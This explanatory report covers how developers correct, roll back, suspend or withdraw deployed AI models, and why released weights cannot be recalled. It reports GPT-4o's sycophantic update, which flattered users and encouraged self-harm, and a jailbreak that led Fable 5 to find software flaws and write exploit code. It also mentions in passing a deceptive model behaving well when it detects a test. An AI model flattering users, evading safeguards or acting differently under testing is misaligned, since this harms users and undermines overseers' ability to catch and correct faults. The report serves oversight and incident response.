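# Recalling and Correcting AI Models After Deployment

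## What recalling or correcting a deployed model involves

An AI model, like a car or a medicine, can prove faulty after people have started using it. Its developer can then repair the model while it stays in use, restore an earlier version, or withdraw the model altogether, which is what people usually mean by a recall. How well these options work depends a good deal on where copies of the model are.

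Suppose a developer learns that one of its language models, the kind of AI system that runs a chatbot, has been telling people to stop taking prescribed medicines. Some of those people use the model in the developer's own app. Others use it through another company's product, such as a pharmacy's help desk, whose software sends each question to the developer's servers and passes back the answer. Some have a copy that runs on their phone or laptop, and others have downloaded the model's weights and run them on their own machines. Who can fix the fault differs across these four channels.

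Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A hosted model runs on servers controlled by its developer or a cloud partner, and users reach it over a network. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and alter. A model can be both if its developer publishes the weights and also runs it as a service.

The ability to recall or correct deployed models also affects how much safety a slow takeoff would provide. In a slow takeoff, AI would go from roughly human ability to far greater ability over years rather than days or months. Some people find this prospect reassuring because systems would fail visibly while they were still too weak to do the worst damage. These warnings would help only if someone could act on them. If the faulty model were by then running on machines that nobody could reach, or inside services that nobody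 dared to interrupt, people would know about the mistake but be unable to fix it.

### Who can change each copy

The developer can change everything in its own app because the model runs on servers the developer controls. A replacement takes effect for every user without their having to do anything.

The pharmacy's help desk uses the same servers, so here too the developer could alter the model or switch it off. But the pharmacy has built its product around how one version answers, and it may use version pinning, which means its software keeps calling that version rather than the newest. If so, the pharmacy will keep using the faulty version after a corrected one is released, until it switches or the developer shuts the old version down. A shutdown can break the pharmacy's product. In *Deployment corrections*, a framework for responding to incidents with AI models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams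 (2023) advise developers to include a right to intervene in their contracts and to have customers keep an older model, ordinary software, or human staff ready as a fallback.

Their framework covers only models to which the developer or another upstream party controls access, and they warn about partner companies that hold a closed model's weights. That situation already exists, by one developer's account. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told a US appeals court that it had no view of its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them. Newsday carried a similar account of the 96-page filing, in which the company denied that it could manipulate Claude inside classified military networks. Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, since it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain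 risk. If its description is right, a developer can have as little control over a deployed model whose weights were never made public as over one that users have downloaded.

On a phone or laptop, the maker of the browser or operating system often decides when a model is updated or removed. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how the Chrome browser downloads, updates and deletes Gemini Nano, a small language model, in the background. In Ellis and Steiner (2025), an exchange on a discussion list for early users of Chrome's built-in AI, Steiner explained that the browser deliberately prevents a website's code from checking which version of the model a visitor has, and that users get no notice of an update. Google can therefore replace copies of the model without asking anyone.

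Apple ties its on-device model to the operating system. According to Apple's notes for app developers, the model it introduced in February 2026 arrives when a person updates to iOS 26.4 or the matching release for other devices. People who put off the update keep the old model, so Apple advises developers to check that their apps work "for people on all model versions". Apple can therefore prepare a correction for every device, but it must wait for owners to accept the update.

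A developer can publish a better version of a model and ask people to switch, but it cannot make them switch if they have downloaded the weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists this control among the benefits of running a model on one's own hardware, since users can keep the same version for as long as they like and don't depend on anyone outside. Running a model this way also makes it hard or impossible to monitor.

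### Recall, rollback, patch and the rest

People use "recall" loosely, but here it means taking a model that is already in use out of use, everywhere or for some users. A withdrawal ends the model's supply. EU law also defines the two separately. A carmaker can stop selling a car while thousands stay on the road, and deleting model weights from a download page likewise leaves existing copies running. With a hosted model, a withdrawal is also a recall, because users never had a copy and can't use the model once the provider stops supplying answers.

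A suspension is a withdrawal that the supplier or the authorities intend to be temporary. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer late that day, but its other models stayed available (Fortune, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". "Suspension" is more exact than "recall" here because the company was working to restore access.

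A rollback replaces the deployed version with an earlier one. A patch corrects a fault while the model stays in use, by changing its weights, its instructions, or the filters around it. These filters are often classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block some of them. Deprecation is the announced retirement of a version by a set date. It gives customers time to move, but the old version stays in service, with any faults it has, until that date.

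Developers have options between a patch and a full shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues list measures that can be combined: blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, shortening the text the model can take in at once, forbidding high-stakes uses, and limiting what the model may do without a person's approval. A developer could, for instance, cut off everyone except a few approved customers in emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues want these smaller tools partly because they expect customers to grow dependent on deployed models, so a company that has only an off switch may hesitate too long before using it.

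### The steps of a correction

Someone has to notice the fault, decide to act, make the fix, get it to the copies of the model, get people to adopt it, and repair the harm already done. An episode at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows how these steps can unfold when the developer holds every copy it needs to change.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it markedly sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. Before launch, the standard tests looked good and a small trial group liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring early use and user feedback, OpenAI could see the fault.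 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators outside the company discovered it, and that the model also encouraged self-harm.

Late discovery of this kind will probably remain common. O'Brien and colleagues point out that tests before release cannot cover every use, that some harms take time to develop, and that a deceptive model might behave well whenever it detects a test. People also find ways to make a released model more capable, such as connecting it to other software, so a model that passed its tests without deception can become dangerous months later.

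Once it saw the fault, OpenAI acted the same night. Other decisions will be harder, because a company that pulls a model loses revenue and may lose customers to a less careful rival. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither yet had many users who depended on it. They want each developer to decide in advance who may order a shutdown, and to use automatic triggers for failures too fast for people to handle, such as the 2012 software glitch that cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. A voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes similar recommendations. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, apply it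 to general-purpose models, including its call for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that stray from their intended use. Such mechanisms do little about copies that the organisation does not control.

A fix often takes two steps, which O'Brien and colleagues call containment and remediation. The developer first limits the spread of the damage, then removes its cause. Late on Sunday, OpenAI patched the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words, to reduce the worst of the behaviour quickly. On Monday it started a rollback to an earlier version. A rollback spares the developer from building anything new, but it helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. When nobody is sure, O'Brien and colleagues provide for pulling several versions at once. If the developer makes a new repair instead, it needs to test whether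 the fault has gone and whether the repair has caused another.

The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. It reached free users overnight and was due to reach paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. None of them had to install anything, so they had the fix as soon as it reached the copies of the model. Casper and colleagues use gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, as the contrasting case because the company had no way to reverse its release.

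Correcting a model does not repair the harm it has already done, which has to be addressed separately. OpenAI's follow-up concerned its own procedures: tests for sycophancy before launch, a commitment to block launches over bad behaviour, and fuller release notes. Restoring the old version did not help people who had already acted on bad advice. O'Brien and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a user obtains the design of a pathogen from a model and circulates it. Closing the user's account can no longer contain that incident, although fixing the model may still prevent another. They suggest notifying customers promptly, starting with safety-critical users, and offering refunds or credits where service has stopped.

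### How much faulty use remains

The following formula is this report's own accounting device, and none of the works cited uses it. It gives the faulty use that is left after a correction, as a share of what there was before:

**faulty use remaining = the sum over channels of (share of use) × (1 − control × uptake × efficacy)**

The share of use is the fraction of the model's total use that passes through a channel. Control is the share of that use that the correcting party can change. Uptake is the share of the use under control in which people install or obey the correction. Efficacy is the share of the faulty behaviour that the correction removes where it is installed. Control, uptake and efficacy multiply because a correction reduces faulty behaviour only where the party can make it, people adopt it, and it works.

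The following figures for the channel of customers' products are invented. The developer can change the model for 90% of the use, since a partner runs the rest on its own servers. Customers who account for 80% of that use move to the corrected version, which removes 90% of the bad answers. Then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.65, so about 35% of the channel's faulty use remains, although none of the three figures looks alarming alone. A perfect fix would reduce this only to 28%, whereas persuading every customer to move to the original fix would reduce it to 19%.

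With equally invented figures for the other channels, the whole account might look like this:

| Channel | Share of use | Control | Uptake | Efficacy | Remaining, as % of all faulty use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's app | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| Customers' products | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10.6 |
| Copies on devices | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Downloaded weights | 0.1 | 0 | n/a | n/a | 10.0 |
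| Total | 1.0 | | | | 29.3 |

Downloaded weights account for a tenth of all use here and a third of the use that remains on the old model. Even if every other channel were fully corrected, that remaining use would not fall below 10% of the total unless some holders of the weights chose to switch.

The formula is crude and could mislead. It measures use rather than harm, and a small channel may contain the people most intent on misuse. It holds each channel's share of use fixed, but users who lose a hosted model may move to a downloaded one. It gives perfect efficacy when a developer shuts a model down, even if people switch to a replacement with the same fault. It also counts only what happens after the correction is released, so it omits the answers GPT-4o gave in the days before its rollback.

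## Suspending, rolling back and patching a model its developer hosts

A developer that hosts its own model can change every copy. It can disable the model, send requests to a different one, restore an earlier version, rewrite the standing instructions, add a classifier, or cut off certain users. Some of these measures take effect almost at once, while others need weeks of work. They also differ in how much useful service they remove along with the fault.

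### How a request reaches a hosted model

Each request from a customer's software includes the name of a model and a key that identifies the customer's account. The provider's servers check that the account may use that model and hasn't reached its limits. They then pass the request, along with the system prompt, to a machine that holds the model's weights. Classifiers may check the request, the answer, or both. The details vary between providers, but a developer can intervene at any of these points.

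The simplest change is to disable the model's name, so that requests using it fail and the customer's software receives an error message. The developer can instead keep the name and route its requests to another model. Customers' products then keep running, but the substitute may be weaker or may phrase its answers in a way that a product's software can't handle. Developers can also route individual requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had high-risk requests fall back to Opus 4.8, one of its less capable models, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

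A rollback also redirects requests, but the provider must first load the earlier weights onto its machines while keeping enough of them running to serve everyone. Editing the system prompt is easier because it only changes text. The weights stay the same, so the new instructions may only partly suppress a tendency the model learned in training.

A classifier also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer trains it on examples of what to block, then sets how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. A stricter setting blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Restricting users requires no training, but the developer has to be able to identify them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that paying customers are easier to identify than people who reach the model through another company's app.

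### A graded toolkit

In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what a developer should do once a dangerous model was in use. Their framework appears to be the first to set out the options systematically. They modelled its stages on a NIST guide to computer security incidents and took much of their list of controls from work by Shevlane and colleagues on evaluating models for extreme risks.

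Companies have since built most of what they listed. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the documentation of four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) and rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use. Fifteen already had commercial technology behind them. Ansari does not use O'Brien and colleagues' five classes of correction, but the two lists match roughly as follows:

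| Correction | Options in O'Brien and colleagues (2023) | Commercial features in Ansari (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricting users | Block named users or groups, or admit only approved ones | Access controls by account, project or role at all four providers |
| Limiting frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Published quotas; Anthropic's run from 50 to 4,000 requests a minute |
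| Restricting capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the text a model can take in, stop customers training it further | Filters at all four providers, some of them adjustable by the customer |
| Restricting uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, limit access to other software | Rules and approval steps for actions a model takes through other software |
| Shutting down | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve | An off-switch at two of the three providers that Ansari studied most closely |

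Ansari's ratings record only whether a provider sells or runs the underlying technology. They assume that the provider cooperates and that users trying to get around the mechanism have low to medium skill. Ansari rated no mechanism as adequate against a state-level operator determined to evade it. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings and gave the same rating on five.

A developer that can suspend or roll back a model also has to decide when to do so, which is why O'Brien and colleagues spend more of their framework on procedure than on technology. They divide the work into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. During preparation, the developer decides what evidence will trigger which response. In one of their examples, proof that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen leads to an emergency meeting. The developer then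 limits the model to approved safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous-generation model until it has fixed the problem.

Monitoring produces false alarms, and staff who see too many start to assume every alert is false. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering some answers, and a high one for a shutdown. One of their hypothetical incidents combines an automatic limit with a decision by the staff on duty. A model begins giving answers unrelated to users' questions between one and two in the morning. The limit cuts off all but essential customers once 3% of responses are unsatisfactory. By five o'clock the security team has traced the problem to interference with customers' requests, and the team's leader shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep.

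For recovery, they set an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, preferably with outside testers involved. They also foresee that contracts promising customers a minimum uptime could push a developer to restore a model too early, unless those contracts make an exception for emergencies.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI could decide on its own to roll back GPT-4o in April 2025. It published a short account of the rollback late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), and a longer one on 2 May. These accounts are the main source for what happened inside the company.

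OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. It expected this update to be subtle, so it made no proactive announcement. OpenAI trains such updates by having the model write answers, scoring them on several measures, and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This time it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

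OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It later said it had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial separately. It believed that together they weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and on 2 May it was still investigating.

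OpenAI's checks before launch missed the model's sycophancy for different reasons. The company had no test for it because its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, not flattery of ordinary ones. The expert testers who tried the model by hand were more concerned about its tone and style.

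Users liked the new model in a small A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions. Their approval is weak evidence when a model may have learned to please people, because flattery can raise the ratings the test collects. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than its expert testers' unease, and later called its decision to launch "the wrong call".

OpenAI said its monitoring after launch, which included user feedback, exposed the fault. VentureBeat described widespread complaints that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI did not explain whether its own monitoring would have caught the problem without those complaints.

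The rollback took a day and returned users to the earlier version of GPT-4o about four days after the faulty one had reached everyone. OpenAI still had the earlier version, which did not have the fault, so it could fix the problem before it fully understood the cause. The company needed no outside approval to restore that version.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work.

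Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private companies and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats the model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would exist, because it doubted any developer could prevent them all.

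Two days later, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found one. Their prompts had led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its cloud service offers Anthropic's models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

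Officials spent hours early the next day, Friday 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, an administration official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The formal order came in the early evening, and less than five hours later, by about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

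Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written the order under export-control powers. Some experts doubt that those powers apply to hosted models. Bloomberg saw a copy of the order, and its report, published in The Straits Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, confirms that Anthropic needed a licence to give access to any foreign national anywhere in the world and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

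Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic cut them off too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. This is Anthropic's own explanation, but it is plausible. An account key shows which customer is paying, and one account may serve thousands of people. According to Ansari, Anthropic collects identity documents only in defined circumstances. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

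### Whether the finding justified a suspension

The government feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern might get hold of the model's hacking abilities, according to Reuters, which also saw Lutnick's letter (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). The news site Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan noted that the evidence for this suspicion was unclear, and that Anthropic denied the White House had raised Chinese access in their conversations.

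Officials also presented the order as a response to Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Sacks's account, reported by Tom's Hardware in *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, the administration acted reluctantly and wanted the model back once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

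Anthropic objected that the finding was too minor to justify such a response. It had seen the technique reveal only a few simple, known vulnerabilities, and it found that other public models, one of them open-weight, could reproduce the results. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, no leading developer could release a new model, since all their safeguards have similar weaknesses. It proposed instead layered protection that makes jailbreaks narrow or expensive, with monitoring to catch those that succeed. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

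Some outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders ordinarily need answered, and that the government's response seemed disproportionate. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

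Her reading supports Anthropic's assessment of how serious the demonstrated result was, but it doesn't show what else the government knew or whether the same technique could have produced something worse. It also can't settle what happened in the talks. An official described hours of requests, but the company's source described a sudden deadline. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence by the time of the order.

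The choice to "fix or withdraw" was also narrower than it sounds, because Anthropic had little chance of training and testing a new classifier in time if the deadline really was 90 minutes. It could perhaps have kept Fable 5 available for other purposes by sending every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 while it worked on a narrower repair. Neither Axios nor Nolan reported that anyone proposed this.

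### Repairing Fable 5 and bringing it back

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Over the following two weeks, the company reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had reported.

Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which is more than Anthropic claimed. Both figures cover only this technique, so they are little help in predicting how the classifier would handle a different one. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or describe how the test was designed.

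The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish a rate. Fable 5's classifiers already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, because Anthropic had set them with what it calls a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the boundary would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous. When a request is flagged, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead, so a false alarm usually means an answer from a weaker model rather than no answer. People doing defensive security work are likely to be affected most, and CyberScoop noted that some of them had already complained about the original safeguards.

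Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would be a notable judgment from a department that had treated the safeguards as inadequate two weeks earlier, but the public account of it comes from Anthropic. Lutnick confirmed that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not endorse the 99% figure.

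Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let over 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). This made the restriction much easier to apply, because Anthropic could check an account's organisation rather than its user's nationality. The list of permitted organisations was in effect the approved-user list that O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping ready, but it was drawn up two weeks into the emergency.

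The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services the next day. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. Anthropic promised to restore it there "as quickly as possible" but gave no date. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

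### Where the time went

A developer can end access to a hosted model within hours, but deciding to do so, repairing the model and restoring it can take days or weeks. The two cases divided their time quite differently:

| Step | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Fable 5, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From release to recognition of the problem | About two days after the rollout finished | Two days, until Amazon's warning |
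| From recognition to the first correction | Less than a day | About a day |
| Carrying out the rollback or cut-off | About 24 hours | Under five hours from the order |
| From the first correction to normal service | One to two days | Nearly 19 days |

Switching Fable 5 off was faster than rolling GPT-4o back, partly because OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT running throughout. Restoring service took longer for Fable 5. OpenAI could return to a satisfactory earlier version, but none of Anthropic's older models, which stayed online, had the same abilities as Fable 5, so customers had to wait for a new safeguard and the government's approval. Two publicised cases are too few to establish a typical duration, and the Fable 5 suspension might have been much shorter if Anthropic and the government had agreed on how serious the fault was.

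To make that agreement easier next time, Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

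The scale would have clarified the June dispute but might not have ended it. Anthropic's case rested on the first two scores, since it considered the jailbreak narrow and its results available elsewhere. An official who believed a hostile group already had the technique would have given more weight to the last score.

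## Why released weights cannot be recalled

Anthropic could take Fable 5 away from every user in an evening because no user had a copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer do this once someone has downloaded them.

### How a model spreads

A developer usually releases weights by uploading them to a public repository, along with a description, a licence and some code for running them. Hugging Face (2026), the best-known repository, reports that it grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. The developer can end the release by deleting the files, but only if nobody has downloaded them yet. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face also lets uploaders require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before they can access a model. This gives the developer a list of people to warn about a fault, although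 the list leaves out anyone who gets the model elsewhere.

Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can no longer stop people from using the model or push out a fix. The files are complete and run without contacting the developer. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, explain that git, the version-tracking system behind Hugging Face and similar sites, gives each user an independent copy, sends no messages back and has no effective "kill switch". The developer can count downloads but can't see what people do with the model on their own machines.

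Resharing puts the model beyond other people's control too. Some downloaders create mirrors by uploading the files again under another account or on another site. Others share them through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server from which anyone could delete it. The French developer Mistral AI released its own Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, according to a report on open-weight models by NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Department of Commerce.

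Compression lets copies run on smaller machines. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Quantization compresses the model by storing each weight less precisely. At 4 bits per weight, it needs about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The compressed file no longer matches the original, so a platform that searches for exact copies would miss it.

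People also make derivative models by fine-tuning the weights, which means training them further on new data, or by merging several models into one. NTIA points out that this takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. If the developer later corrects the original, each derivative keeps the fault until its maker repeats the fine-tuning or merging with the corrected version, and some makers will have abandoned their projects by then.

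Companies load released weights onto their own servers and sell access. Each company then has the same controls over its copy as the provider of any hosted model, but the developer that trained the model can only ask the company to use those controls.

Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months and that people had made over 300,000 derivatives of them. Hugging Face's figures for 2026 were 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, listed 151,448 Qwen derivatives, about half of Alibaba's figure, perhaps because Hugging Face counts only models on its own site. That total was growing by 180 to 210 a day. Download counts are a poor measure of users because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, and they leave out copies that people share by other means.

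The same is true of leaked or stolen weights, because those copies can go through every one of these steps. The developer has a better legal position, though, since it never licensed anyone to share the model. This helps it get copies removed from websites that respond to legal notices, but not from strangers' hard drives.

### Four attempted withdrawals

The best-known leak is that of Meta's LLaMA language model. Meta had offered the weights only to approved researchers, but in March 2023 they appeared online as a BitTorrent download. The torrent stayed in circulation even though Meta sent takedown notices to websites. NTIA cites the leak in discussing how people can remove a model's safeguards and share the modified model.

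In April 2024, Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 a few hours after releasing it because its researchers had forgotten to test it for toxicity (abusive or hateful output). Several people had already downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, which hosted open models, had put WizardLM-2 on its servers almost at once, and its blog post about the withdrawal still invited readers to try it. Another host, Featherless, still listed a re-uploaded copy in 2026 (*lucyknada/microsoft_WizardLM-2-7B*, 2024). Microsoft had released the model under the Apache licence, which permits use and sharing, and Gagnon and colleagues note that Microsoft cannot retract that permission.

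Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, had long been public when Runway ML removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. In December 2023, Stanford researchers had found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION, a database that developers used to train such models. LAION's managers took the database down and later released a cleaned version. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, then called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce abuse images. Runway removed the model days after another researcher asked why it was still available. The company described the removal as a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained.

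Only Runway's own page for Stable Diffusion v1.5 disappeared. Comfy-Org's archive, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, contains a file with the same hash, or digital fingerprint, as Runway's. When aki0327 reported on Hugging Face's forum that the original page was missing, someone replied with the address of another copy. DeepInfra, a commercial host, still had a page for the model a year after the removal.

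In late 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma, when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, invented an allegation and linked to news stories that didn't exist. Google said in a statement, reproduced in TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*, that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions on the site, which it had never intended. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface. Gemma is an open-weight model, so people who had downloaded it could also keep using it. Blackburn wrote to Google again on 21 November because she considered its response inadequate, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s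 Feet to the Fire* (2025).

Users in a Google forum thread, *Gemma 3 API not working*, later reported that Gemma 3 was no longer available through the programming interface as well, while the newer Gemma 4 still worked. This would not have affected downloaded copies of Gemma 3.

These accounts show that copies survived each withdrawal, but none measures how much use fell. The missing official page may well have deterred many casual users.

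### The value of keeping the choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a general argument for caution about irreversible choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered decisions such as whether to build on wild land. If people will learn more about the costs of an irreversible choice later, making it now removes the option of acting on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss counts against the choice even for someone who doesn't mind risk itself.

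An example with invented numbers shows how their reasoning applies to a model. Releasing the weights now brings a benefit of 10, while hosting the model for a year brings 6. There is a 10% chance that the model has a grave flaw, which would cause harm of 200 if the weights were public, but only 20 if the developer hosted the model and could correct it.

| Choice | No equivalent open model exists | An equivalent open model already exists |
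| --- | --- | --- |
| Release the weights now | 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10 | 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10 |
| Host for a year | 6 − 0.1 × 20 = +4 | 6 − 0.1 × 200 = −14 |

Hosting is better by 14 in the first column, even though the model is probably fine. Hosting stays better as long as the chance of a flaw exceeds about 2.2%. It also lets the developer publish the weights after a year if nothing has gone wrong, an advantage the +4 does not include.

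The second column assumes that another open model has the same flaw and that people will do the same harm with it. The loss of 200 then happens whatever the developer decides, so hosting reduces the benefit without preventing any harm, and release is better by 4. With these numbers, release is still better if the existing model would cause only part of the harm, as long as that part is more than 160 of the 200.

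The case for waiting also depends on whether a year of hosting would reveal the flaw. Some faults appear only after someone fine-tunes the weights, which ordinary users of a hosted model can't do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* therefore recommends full-access audits before release, in which testers retrain the model to see how dangerous it could become. It also suggests releasing a model in stages and watching what happens at each stage.

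### Counting only the added risk

Defenders of open models often argue that a release should be judged only by the risk it adds. NTIA adopted this principle, which it calls marginal risk, and most commenters on its inquiry agreed with it. Assessing marginal risk means comparing an open model with closed models, with other technologies such as search engines, and with the open models that people already have. If people can find the same dangerous instructions just as easily with a search engine, withholding the model does not protect anyone from them.

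Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal and favours open weights, applies a similar test in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He accepts that release is effectively irreversible, but would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would substantially reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected that one eventually would.

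This reply is sound when the equivalent model is already public, as in the second column of the table, but much weaker when a developer only expects a rival to publish one. Suppose two developers have equivalent models and neither has released its weights. If each expects the other to publish, each will prefer −10 to −14 and publish too, whereas if each expects the other to wait, each will prefer +4 to −10 and wait. Both would be better off if they waited, but the added-risk argument could lead both to publish. It is plausible that a developer would expect a rival to publish, since Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the leading closed ones by only 6 to 12 months.

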